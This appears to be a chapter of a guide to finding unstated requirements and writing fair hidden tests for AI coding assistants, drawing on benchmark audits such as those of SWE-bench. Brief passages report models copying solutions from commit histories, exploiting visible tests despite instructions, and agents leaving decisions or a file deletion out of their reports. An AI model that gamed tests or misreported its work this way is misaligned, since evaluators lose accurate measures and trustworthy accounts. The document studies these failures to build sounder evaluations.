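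Asking a model for a critical review worked reliably only when the model reviewed the request itself. When Mitsui showed a model the request, code and tests and asked where the code might depart from the requester's intention, the model named the point deliberately left open in the request in only 4 of 30 reviews. All 30 reviews of the request included that point, but they typically listed seven points each, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned the one left open. The others weren't necessarily wrong, but someone would have had to sort through them.

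There are four main ways to find candidate requirements. Using records the team already has takes the fewest resources, and having a model write many versions of the same program takes the most.

### Searching the team's own record

Incidents, review comments, reverted changes and bug reports often show where somebody noticed a missing requirement. Bugs that developers fixed as "obviously wrong" without argument are especially useful, because everyone probably took the requirement for granted and so never wrote it down. Git's standard message for undoing a change begins with "Revert", so `git log --grep='^Revert'` lists most reverted changes.

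After an incident, it helps to ask why nobody noticed sooner. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes 22 failures in one AI agent system that occurred while every automatic indicator showed no problem. Before fixing such a failure, the system's developers had to identify what triggered it, what spread it and what concealed it, and then consider new invariants. A missing check often conceals the failure, and a team can add that check as a test.

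There are more review comments, so teams usually need software to sort them. *Workstream* (2026) presents a tool that collects a year of comments on merged changes and sorts them into nine categories by searching for phrases such as "off by one". *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective system at the Japanese company GA technologies. It started with 3,579 comment threads from 19 repositories and discarded those that were too specific or of little value. A model then reviewed the code change behind each remaining comment without seeing the comment itself. The system kept a comment only if the model failed to raise the same point in up to three attempts, which happened in 627 of 974 recorded tests.

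This filter removes much of what a model already knows, but it may remove too much for a team testing a coding assistant. Models can often spot a security flaw when asked and still write it into their own code, so an assistant may break a rule that a reviewing model would point out.

Teams should also keep the original comments. Asada and colleagues examined 12 rules that a model had extracted from comments. Only 2 of the rules' 56 clauses were explicit in the source, and the researchers found no corresponding passage for 16 of them. In one case, a reviewer had suggested only a maximum and minimum length for a list, but the extracted rule added a warning about work that grows with the number of items. The system later applied the rule to error notifications inside a loop. The warning may be good advice, but the reviewer hadn't asked for it.

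The record contains only requirements that somebody has already broken and noticed, and it often leaves out the reason. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that reviewers gave no clear explanation for 67.9% of the rejected coding-agent changes it sampled.

Old failures may also no longer occur. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) used commits, change logs and a diary to compile 118 failures by agents working on a personal repository, then replayed five of them. The current model completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not return even without the fix. This is weak evidence, with only three runs per condition, but it is a reason to rerun an old case before assuming that the assistant still gets it wrong.

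### Going through a fixed list of questions

A fixed list can reveal requirements that nobody has broken yet. Before anyone writes code, the team goes through the request and asks the same questions each time:

| Topic | Question | Requirement it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | What must stay true throughout? | Money that leaves one account arrives in another |
| Forbidden behaviour | What must the software never do? | It never writes outside the project folder |
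| Boundaries | What happens at zero, at the limit, or with no data? | An order of exactly $100 gets no discount |
| Ties | What if two answers are equally good? | Products with the same price keep their catalogue order |
| Failures | What remains if the program stops halfway? | A half-written file never replaces the old one |

Mitsui created the 40 tasks from nine categories. Several overlap with this table, but the nine also include rounding, type conversion, letter case, units, and side effects. These are useful additions for code that does calculations or processes text.

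Each open point needs a test input that gives different results depending on how the point is resolved. One of Mitsui's examples is a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius. If the open point is whether to reject a negative radius, `volume_sphere(3.5)` is useless because the function returns the same volume either way. With `volume_sphere(-2)`, a version that rejects negative radii raises an error, while one that accepts them returns −33.51.

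Models can do much of this work. Mitsui gave two models only the request and the function's name and parameters, and they listed the open points and suggested inputs. One model suggested an input that distinguished the two versions on 31 of the 40 tasks, and the other did so on 36. A team should probably expect lower rates, because a model had drafted the tasks and so chosen open points that models can recognise.

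A list of general questions rarely uncovers rules specific to one business. It may prompt someone to ask how to handle ties, for example, but it won't suggest that a cancelled order should still count towards a customer's loyalty bonus.

### Listing the assumptions in finished code

Once an assistant has written the code, a model can compare it with the request and list the choices that the request did not settle. AssumptionMiner, the tool that Wu built for this purpose, works as follows:

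1. A model writes code for the request.
2. A new prompt contains both the request and the code. It asks the model to list every design decision that the request doesn't require, with at least one realistic alternative for each.
3. In the same response, the model turns each decision into a record with a category, a description, a reason, the alternatives, and ratings for confidence and severity.
4. A separate program links each record to lines of code by looking for words from the record in the relevant parts of the code.
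5. A developer confirms each assumption or replaces it with an alternative.

For the login function that stores passwords as MD5 hashes, part of a record might look like this:

```json
{
  "category": "Security",
  "description": "Passwords are hashed with MD5",
  "alternatives": ["bcrypt"],
  "severity": "high"
}
```

The alternative makes the record useful for testing because it describes what the code could have done instead.

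Wu compared the tool's lists with a reference list of 676 assumptions in 180 programs. Precision is the share of the tool's assumptions that match one in the reference list. Recall is the share of reference assumptions that the tool found. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Wu first counted a match whenever the two assumptions belonged to the same category, such as error policy, and then also required them to describe the same design decision.

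| Method | F1, same category | F1, same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only the comments in the code | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| Those two models combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.806 |

GPT-4o wrote the reference list, so its own scores are probably inflated. The combined models had a precision of 0.810 and a recall of 0.823, for an F1 of 0.816.

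Matching by category is too easy a standard. Four of the six categories each appear in at least 75% of the tasks, so a program that ignored the code and always reported one assumption from each of the four would score about 0.82, as high as the combined models. The stricter score of 0.66 is more informative. It means that about a third of the assumptions on each list had no match on the other. This figure is approximate because Wu matched descriptions with an automatic similarity measure, which agreed with human judgment on 24 of 30 pairs.

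The tool tended to miss choices that are not obvious in the code. For example, `users = {}` keeps all accounts in memory, so they disappear when the program stops, but nothing in the line mentions storage. The tool also reported assumptions that weren't there, such as a rule that login tokens expire after an hour. Single models scored only about 0.5 on security even by the easier standard, but the data contained just five security assumptions. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

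Asking the model about finished code worked better than asking it what questions it would put to the requester before coding. In an early trial on 30 tasks, AssumptionMiner's prompt scored 0.59 by the easier standard, and the pre-coding prompt scored 0.37.

A separate review also finds decisions that the coding agent does not report. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Code change 40 functions in six open-source projects. It then combined the decisions in the agent's reports with those found by a separate run of the same model that had not read the reports. Of the 262 decisions, 116 (44.3%) appeared only in the separate review, 89 only in the agent's reports, and 57 in both. A team should therefore use both sources, although many of the decisions may not matter.

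In one demonstration, the request was "Add Brotli decoding support", for a Python library that fetches web pages. Brotli is a compression format. The review found five decisions, including one about package versions. Brotli needed a newer version of a supporting package than the library required, so some users would install the update and still not get the feature. The review took about 90 seconds and cost $0.17, compared with $0.47 for writing the code.

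### Looking for disagreement between programs

If a request leaves something open, a model may settle it differently each time. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses these differences to detect unclear requests. It has a model write test inputs, then varies them automatically, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A model then writes several programs for the same request, and the system runs them all on the same inputs. If every output matches, the system treats the request as clear. Otherwise, it groups the programs by behaviour, shows the model one from each group, and has it write questions about the differences. For a request to sort a list, the question might be whether the order should be ascending or descending.

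The system flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems as unclear. When ten people answered its questions, GPT-4's success rate across all the problems rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. But the participants could see test cases with the expected outputs, so they always had a source for the right answer, while a real requester may not have decided yet what the code should do.

Programs can also behave differently because one has a bug, and questions about that difference are pointless. CONTRA, which Fang and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore starts with the questions instead. A model lists questions, each with two plausible answers, until two rounds in a row produce nothing new. It then removes questions that don't concern required behaviour or that the request already answers.

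For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that follow one answer and three that follow the other. The system runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it. The system keeps the question if the stable outputs for the two answers differ on at least one input. Finally, a model chooses which of these questions to ask, one at a time, and drops any that earlier replies have settled.

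Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA with four models on a benchmark for clarifying questions. Precision is the share of questions that matched a new point on the benchmark's list, and recall is the share of the listed points that the questions covered. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself what to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
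| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA, up to five questions | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |
| CONTRA, all surviving questions | 21.6% | 50.2% | 28.9% |

A team looking for requirements to test doesn't have to stop at five questions, so the last row is the most relevant. About one in five surviving questions matched a point on the list, and together the questions covered half the points. Some of the points not covered had been among the original candidates. With GPT-5-mini, comparing programs raised precision from 28.0% to 36.2% but lowered recall from 38.9% to 34.6%. A question that fails the comparison may still be good, because seven inputs can easily show no difference between programs even when one exists.

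Mitsui tested a similar method that writes only two programs for each open point. The method raised the number of tasks with a distinguishing input from 31 to 37 for one model and from 36 to 37 for the other. But in one task, the chosen input exposed a bug in one of the benchmark's two reference programs instead of the intended difference, so someone should check why two programs disagree before recording a requirement.

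### When every program agrees

Because a model often fills a gap the same way every time, agreement between programs does not show that the request was complete. Richter and Papadakis use the term semantic collapse for cases where all the programs a model writes for a task behave the same way on the test inputs. They call the collapse detrimental if that behaviour is wrong. The table shows how often detrimental collapse happened with GPT-4.1-mini on the original benchmark prompts:

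| Programs per task | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7% | 19.6% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 11.1% | 32.4% |
| 25 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 26.4% |

Some of these failures, especially on the difficult LiveCodeBench problems, come from the model's lack of skill rather than a gap in the prompt, but agreement hides both kinds of error. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, helped a little. On MBPP+, an increase from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3%.

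Generating more programs also helps, but it quickly gets expensive. If *k* programs all behave alike, one can be 95% confident only that the next has less than a 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) chance of behaving differently. That limit is about 26% for ten programs and 11% for 25. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 programs per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 problems in MBPP+ with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the result would show only what the model tends to write.

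Asking questions only where generated programs disagree doesn't remove the problem, because the programs can all agree on a wrong behaviour. Richter and Papadakis simulated a process like ClarifyGPT's with GPT-4.1-mini on MBPP+ prompts that lacked a requirement. A second model, which was given the correct behaviour, answered the questions. The success rate rose from 32.7% to 51.3%, but in 32.3% of tasks the programs agreed on a wrong behaviour from the start, so the process produced no questions. By the end, the programs agreed on every task, but their shared behaviour was wrong in 48.7% of tasks.

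Using models from different companies may reveal more unstated requirements. Mitsui cites a benchmark of ambiguous tasks in which two programs differed on 28% of inputs when they came from the same model and 57% when they came from different models. CONTRA relies less on chance disagreement because it requires the programs to differ, but a model must first identify the question on which they should differ.

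### One request, four procedures

Suppose that the team behind the imaginary poll website receives this request: "Let people download a poll's results as a CSV file."

The team first searches its old bug reports and review comments. In one bug report, a poll option called `=1+1` appeared as 2 in a spreadsheet because the spreadsheet treated the text as a formula. In a review comment on another feature, a developer insisted that withdrawn votes must not count.

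Next, the team goes through the fixed list. The totals in the file should match those on the page. The file must not reveal who voted for what. A poll without votes should produce a valid file, and tied options need a fixed order. If the server fails halfway, the user shouldn't receive a partial file that looks complete.

The assistant then writes this function:

```python
def results_csv(poll):
    out = io.StringIO()
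    table = csv.writer(out)
    table.writerow(["option", "votes"])
    counts = Counter(vote.option for vote in poll.votes)
    table.writerows(counts.most_common())
    return out.getvalue()
```

When a model compares the function with the request, it lists three assumptions: the most popular option comes first, commas separate the columns, and people can download the results while voting is open. Each has a realistic alternative. For example, spreadsheet programs in some countries expect semicolons instead of commas.

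Finally, the team has a model write several more programs and runs them all on a poll in which Red has three votes and Blue has none. Some programs, like the original, go through the votes and leave Blue out. Others go through the poll's options and list Blue with a zero. All of them use commas, so this comparison alone would not have led the team to ask about semicolons.

The team now has eleven candidates, though it has yet to decide which ones the software really needs:

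| Candidate requirement | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| Text that looks like a formula stays text | Bug report |
| Withdrawn votes do not count | Review comment |
| Totals match those on the page | Fixed list: invariants |
| The file does not show how anyone voted | Fixed list: forbidden behaviour |
| A poll without votes produces a valid file | Fixed list: boundaries |
| Tied options appear in a fixed order | Fixed list: ties |
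| A failed download does not look complete | Fixed list: failures |
| Options appear in the same order as on the page | Assumptions in the code |
| The separator suits the user's country | Assumptions in the code |
| Results stay hidden until voting ends | Assumptions in the code |
| Options without votes appear with a zero | Disagreement between programs |

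## Deciding which unstated requirements a test may fairly check

The poll team has eleven candidate requirements for its CSV download, and its request mentions none of them. If the assistant fails a hidden test for one, it may have inferred badly, or it may have had no way of knowing about the requirement. The team therefore has to decide which requirements it can fairly test without stating them in the prompt.

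### Too little in the prompt, or too much

Gabor encountered this problem after finding that the git clone let users change files outside the repository. As an auditor of benchmarks, Gabor would have called a test for that fault too strict, because it would penalise the agent for breaking a rule nobody had given it. The usual remedy is to add the rule to the instructions. But a prompt that lists every constraint, side effect and edge case leaves the agent nothing to infer, so the task measures only how well it follows instructions and writes code. Gabor suggested leaving out requirements that would be obvious to a human developer and seeing which assumptions agents fail to make.

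Gabor also suspects that fully specified tasks help explain why benchmark scores overstate how useful agents are. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the study of maintainers described earlier, fits this view.

Some benchmark builders take the opposite position. In *BackendForge* (2026), which asks agents to build the server side of applications, one model proposes hidden tests and another rejects any that check behaviour the written specification does not "uniquely" support. Reading too much into the task was among the most common reasons for rejection. This policy protects agents from unfair tests, but it would also exclude a test for the fault in the git clone.

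The main objection to Gabor's proposal is that the test's author decides what is obvious, and the author already knows the answer. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for task writers, gives the example of cleaning up misspelt invoices. The task author's solution catches every typo in the data, but this doesn't show that the task is fair, because the same author chose the typos and could easily have chosen ones the solution would miss. The guide recommends checking whether the reference solution runs commands that reveal the problem before fixing it. Going straight to the fix suggests that the solution relies on inside knowledge.

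The git case supports the objection, since git's developers took about ten years to add the check that Gabor considers obvious. DevIntent acknowledges that one person decided what each developer "intended", and that nobody could have inferred some of the resulting rules.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published on 23 February 2026, shows what happens when tests depend on information the agent lacks. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

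| Fault | What it means | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | They require one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Wide tests | They check functions missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other faults | | 5.1% |
| All faults | | 59.4% |

The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, and any faults among the 362 unaudited tasks would raise that share.

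A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. The issue is a request for diagrams of a program to include its type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A solution without a function of that name fails at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

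One task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has wide tests, meaning that they check more than the task description covers. The description covers one problem, which is that the function `nthroot_mod` omits zero from its list of solutions to certain equations. The developers' change fixed this problem and two others, and the tests check all three, so OpenAI often saw models make the requested repair correctly and still fail.

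Sometimes a test checks a requirement that no amount of skill would help a coding assistant infer. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a Django task whose tests require the exact return value `"0-0-0"`, which is not in the issue. None of the 15 patches examined resolved the task.

### When memory looks like inference

A model that has seen the fix in training can still pass such a test, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's `edit_only` parameter. Another model that reasons as well as any developer but has never seen the fix will probably choose a different design and fail. From the scores alone, the first model will look better at working out what developers want.

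GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. To find out how widespread memorisation was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark, changing its approach over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recited the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where the developers had inserted it.

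Memory can also inflate results on fair tests, because a model may recall a requirement from its training data instead of inferring it. Testing on private code reduces this risk, but the agent may still find the answer in the project folder. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A team that turns an old change into a test should therefore remove that change and everything after it from the history the agent can read.

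### Two audits of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in July, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

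Between the two audits, OpenAI changed what it counted as unfair. In February, a test was too wide if it checked functionality the description did not specify. The corresponding July category covered only omitted requirements that were "not reasonably inferable". The investigating agents could read the repository, which helped them separate real gaps from ambiguities that nearby code resolves. Under the July definition, a hidden test may check a requirement recorded in the project even if the prompt omits it.

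An independent auditor had already criticised SWE-bench Pro on LessWrong on 24 February, the day after OpenAI recommended it. The auditor examined 100 randomly chosen problems with help from Claude and reported that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task, for example, was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an address. Another task's tests wrongly required an "is not one of" operator to return false for a value that was not on the list.

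Lenient tests were less prominent in OpenAI's audit. They were the fault that engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the investigating agents put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI's reviewers may have missed some lenient tests because they saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, whereas the independent audit took a random sample. Yao and colleagues' extra tests also suggest that leniency is widespread, since they rejected 29.2% of the passing attempts on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

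To make its strict tests fair, SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task's prompt, taken partly from the reference solution. According to the independent audit, these lists often reveal far more of the implementation than an agent needs to pass the tests. Some prompts therefore included instructions for writing code that the tests never checked.

A team can tolerate some bad tests if it only wants to choose between two assistants, but not if it wants to know how often an assistant meets an unstated requirement, because unfair tests change that rate. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed their ranking (rank correlation 0.958).

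### Leaving requirements out on purpose

A benchmark can be built around unstated requirements and still set limits on what it may test. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding tasks in ten languages, written by native speakers who are also programmers. Each task depends on local knowledge that the instructions deliberately leave implicit. In one, the agent must fit Japanese log messages into lines 40 columns wide. The text may contain invisible characters that modify the preceding character, and the code must not count them towards the width. The strongest of six models passed 63.1% of the time.

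Kim and colleagues allow a test only if the agent could infer the tested behaviour from the instructions, the input data or knowledge familiar to ordinary adults or programmers in the country concerned. If a task involves a specialist field such as law, the instructions must cite or attach the relevant reference. They must also state unambiguously any requirement that isn't part of the challenge, including the output format.

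The range of cases a test can draw on must also be limited. The rules for where a line may break in Czech form a closed set, so the prompt can give a few examples and say that the remaining rules also apply, and the tests can then check those remaining rules. German sales tax has too many exceptions for this, so the task about it fixes a date and a list of products, and the tests use only those.

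A model first judged whether each tested behaviour was inferable, and two rounds of human review followed. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of the tasks across all the checks. Even people trying to write fair tests of implicit requirements evidently need someone else to check their tests.

### A rule for admitting a hidden test

A team can combine these precautions into four questions about each candidate requirement:

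1. Where could the assistant have found it?
2. Would independent developers meet it if they had only the shortened prompt and the same files?
3. Could a valid solution fail the test?
4. What harm follows if the code misses it?

If only the requester knows a requirement, it is unfair to test the code for it, so the team must either state the requirement or test whether the assistant asks about it. If the requirement is recorded in the project, the team should check that the assistant can open the relevant file. If it comes from general practice, the prompt should at least say what the software is for.

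Even an author who asks where the information is may overestimate what other people would infer. In one DeepSWE task that Yao and colleagues examined, for example, the agent had to add a property called `is_following_end` to a scrolling text window. The name could mean that the window is currently showing the last line, or that it will also keep scrolling as new lines arrive. The reference solution used the second meaning, but all 30 attempts used the first. The original tests did not cover the case where the two meanings differ, but every attempt would have failed a new test based on the reference solution. One more sentence in the prompt would have removed the ambiguity. By their measure, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts left at least one requirement ambiguous in this way.

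Only people can show what a competent developer would do. Yao and colleagues instead judged what a reader could infer by what most models do, which is easy but unreliable. As they point out, an agent may recognise a requirement and skip it because its instructions tell it to keep changes small.

A fair requirement can still have an unfair test. Suppose that three people voted for Red and a fourth withdrew their vote for it. Either of these assertions would catch a program that counts the withdrawn vote:

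```python
assert results_csv(poll) == "option,votes\r\nRed,3\r\n"

rows = list(csv.reader(io.StringIO(results_csv(poll))))
assert any("Red" in row and "3" in row for row in rows)
```

The first test also rejects a correct file that has different headings or lists Blue with no votes, while the second accepts such files. The second still assumes that commas separate the columns and that the function is called `results_csv`, so the prompt has to state both details, or the team would repeat the mistake in the Pylint task. A good way to find such assumptions is to write two or three deliberately different valid solutions and run the test on each.

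If developers often miss a requirement but a miss would do little harm, the team can drop it and accept either behaviour. If a miss would do serious harm, the team should state the requirement in the prompt, as it should with the timing rule for Django's password check. Serious harm doesn't make a hidden test fair, but among the fair tests, the team should first write those that catch the most harmful misses.

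### Measuring whether developers agree

The most direct way to find out what developers would infer is to have several of them each write the code alone from the shortened prompt and the project files. They should not have discussed the feature with the requester. Asking them whether a requirement is obvious would reveal it, and most requirements sound obvious once mentioned. The same solutions can be used to assess every candidate requirement in the task.

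The team then counts how many solutions meet each requirement. It should choose the passing mark before it sees the results. One reasonable standard is that a requirement which half of all developers would miss should rarely get through. If each developer has a 50% chance of meeting it, all of a group of five will do so 3% of the time (0.5⁵), and at least eight of ten will do so about 5% of the time. The larger group is much less likely to exclude a fair requirement:

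| Share of all developers who would meet the requirement | Chance that 5 of 5 meet it | Chance that at least 8 of 10 meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5% |
| 80% | 33% | 68% |
| 90% | 59% | 93% |

Developers may leave out a requirement because they are in a hurry, so it helps to show it to them afterwards and ask whether they would accept its absence as a mistake. Hindsight makes people more likely to say yes, so their answers can explain a low count but shouldn't replace it.

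Someone also has to decide whether each proposed test is fair, and two people should do so separately. Simple agreement can be misleading when they admit most of the tests, because they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers consider 50 tests. Both admit 30, both reject 10, and each admits five that the other rejects, so they agree on 80% of the tests. Each admits 70%, so they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

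The individual disagreements are often more useful than the score. For *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark on programming networked games, two experts independently reviewed 195 graded submissions. Only three disagreements arose, caused by ambiguous task descriptions and uncertainty about how to interpret the behaviour. When reviewers disagree about a test, the team should first check whether a clearer prompt would resolve the disagreement.

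### Six requirements for the poll download

Suppose the poll team gives its request and repository to ten developers and sets the passing mark at eight. The counts in this table are invented.

| Requirement | Where the information is | Developers who met it | Harm if missed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file does not show how anyone voted | General practice | 10 of 10 | Private votes become public | Test |
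| Withdrawn votes do not count | Code of the results page | 9 of 10 | Wrong result | Test |
| A poll without votes produces a valid file | General practice | 8 of 10 | Error page | Test |
| Text that looks like a formula stays text | General practice, and a bug report outside the repository | 2 of 10 | A spreadsheet may run a stranger's formula | State |
| The separator suits the user's country | Only with the requester | 1 of 10 | Columns run together | State |
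| Results stay hidden until voting ends | Only with the requester | 4 of 10 | Early results influence later voters | Ask |

Eight of the ten developers missed the formula requirement, which a security specialist might well call general practice. Failing the assistant for missing it too would hold it to a higher standard than the people it works with. The harm is still too serious to ignore, but one sentence in the prompt is enough to prevent it.

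Only the requester can decide which separator to use and whether to hide results. The team can choose one separator for all its downloads and state it in every request. But whether to hide results depends on what a particular poll is for, and both answers are sensible, so the team leaves this out of the prompt and checks whether the assistant asks.

These decisions can change when the project changes. If the results page later hid the totals while voting was open, developers who read its code would probably apply the same rule to the download. The team could then repeat the survey and perhaps move the requirement from "ask" to "test". It should therefore keep the evidence for each decision next to the test. Ganhotra similarly recommends that public benchmark scores come with a list of the hidden requirements that the tests rely on. OpenAI published the findings of both its audits but not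 its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check which requirements it considered inferable.

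## Writing the tests and calculating the result

To find out whether an assistant failed to infer a requirement or can't write code that meets it, a team can run the same test on code from a complete prompt and from a shortened one. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the complete prompt.
2. Delete the requirements under test to make the shortened prompt.
3. Keep one stated test that an assistant can pass using only the shortened prompt.
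4. Write one hidden test for each deleted requirement.
5. Run both prompts many times, each time in a fresh environment.
6. Score each requirement separately.

The team should delete only requirements that a hidden test may fairly check.

### The two prompts

Take an invented example. An online shop wants its customers to be able to download invoices, and the complete prompt reads:

> Our shop sells to customers worldwide. Add a page at `/invoices/<id>/pdf` where a logged-in customer can download an invoice as a PDF. Only the customer who owns the invoice may download it. Customers' names must appear correctly in any alphabet. A download must not change any stored data.

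The shortened prompt stops after the second sentence. The remaining text should be identical in both versions, so that nothing else can explain a difference in the results, and it must not hint at what the team deleted. If the second sentence said "download their invoices", the word "their" would still suggest ownership. The page's address stays in because the tests need it.

A team's past conversations with coding agents are a good source of complete prompts, because people often add requirements as they work. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, turned such records into test tasks. In 87.6% of the tasks, at least one later message contributed to the requirements. For work done in a single conversation, task descriptions written from the first message alone covered 49% of the requirements on average, while those written from the whole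 conversation covered 78%. For work that took several conversations, the figures were 26% and 75%.

The original first message is therefore a realistic model for a shortened prompt. But it may omit details that only the requester knew, and the team has to add them to the shortened prompt.

Deleting several requirements at once saves runs, but the omissions can affect each other. Yang and colleagues found that success on an omitted requirement varies with what else the prompt lists. If the result for one requirement is especially important, the runs are worth repeating with only that requirement deleted.

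The stated test and the hidden test for ownership can share a helper function:

```python
def download(customer, invoice):
    url = f"/invoices/{invoice.id}/pdf"
    return log_in(customer).get(url, follow_redirects=True).data

def test_owner_can_download():       # stated
    assert download(ana, anas_invoice).startswith(b"%PDF")

def test_other_customer_cannot():    # hidden
    assert not download(ben, anas_invoice).startswith(b"%PDF")
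```

The tests check that the file begins with the characters `%PDF`, as every PDF file does, so they don't depend on the layout of the invoice. They follow redirects because some programs send the browser to a second address where the file is stored.

The hidden test must stay outside the folder the agent can read. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), a study of how visible tests affect generated code, found that models passed 35% to 55% more tests when the prompt included the tests. Models improved even when the prompt told them not to use the tests.

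### Matching the test to the requirement

The ownership test tries one example and checks the result. Other requirements need different kinds of test:

| What the prompt omits | Suitable test | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| An invariant | Property-based test | The parts of a split payment add up to the total |
| A forbidden action | Try the action and check that it fails | Ben requests Ana's invoice |
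| A ban on side effects | Compare files and database before and after | A download changes no records |
| Behaviour with no exact right answer | Related-input check | An extra search filter never adds results |
| A rule about the code itself | Static analysis | Password code does not use MD5 |
| Readability or good design | Model judge with a rubric | The new page fits the project's structure |

A property-based test states a condition that must hold for every valid input, and a testing library then generates many inputs to look for an exception. Suppose that several customers can share the cost of an order. This test uses Hypothesis, a Python library:

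```python
@given(st.integers(0, 10_000), st.integers(1, 50))
def test_shares_add_up(cents, people):
    assert sum(split(cents, people)) == cents
```

A function that returns `[cents // people] * people` divides 900 cents correctly among three people but loses a cent when the total is 1,000. Someone choosing examples by hand might pick only totals that divide evenly, while Hypothesis will quickly find one that doesn't.

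Example-based tests are still useful alongside property-based ones. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds for 16 HumanEval problems whose standard solutions contained bugs. Each kind found 11 of the bugs, and together they found 13. Property-based tests were better at revealing slow code, and example-based tests were better at checking particular boundaries and patterns.

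A model can suggest properties, but someone needs to review them. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, reports that properties written by models are often false or trivial, such as that a function returns the right type of value. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an agent wrote property-based tests for Python packages, and 56% of its bug reports were valid.

The method also works on larger software. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), an agent's tests revealed 65 new bugs in ten programs, including compilers and databases, and the programs' maintainers confirmed them. Most of the bugs the researchers reported were wrong results, which a search for crashes would miss. But some documented properties were hard to test because the program's output did not show the behaviour they described.

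A test for a forbidden action should try the action and check that it fails. It also needs a matching test that the action succeeds when permitted, because a download page that refuses everyone would pass the ownership test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly recommends testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't. Here the stated test checks that a permitted download works, so a run counts as meeting the ownership requirement only if it passes both tests.

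Side effects often don't appear in a function's output, so the test has to look at what the code leaves behind:

```python
def test_download_changes_nothing():
    before = snapshot(database, files)
    download(ana, anas_invoice)
    assert snapshot(database, files) == before
```

The helper function `snapshot` records the contents of every table and file. The team should exclude from the comparison any changes that a reasonable solution might make, such as a new line in an access log. Comparing snapshots of the project folder from before and after a run can also show what an agent did while it worked. This would have exposed the deletion of `.env.old`, whatever the agent wrote in its final message.

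Some requests, such as searching invoices for "recent large orders", have no exact right answer, but adding the filter "unpaid" should never produce an invoice that was missing before. A related-input check runs the code on two inputs like these and compares the answers. SQLancer, a tool for testing databases, checks a fixed relation between queries in this way. Code can be wrong on both inputs and still pass, as a search that never finds anything would, so at least one example should have a known result.

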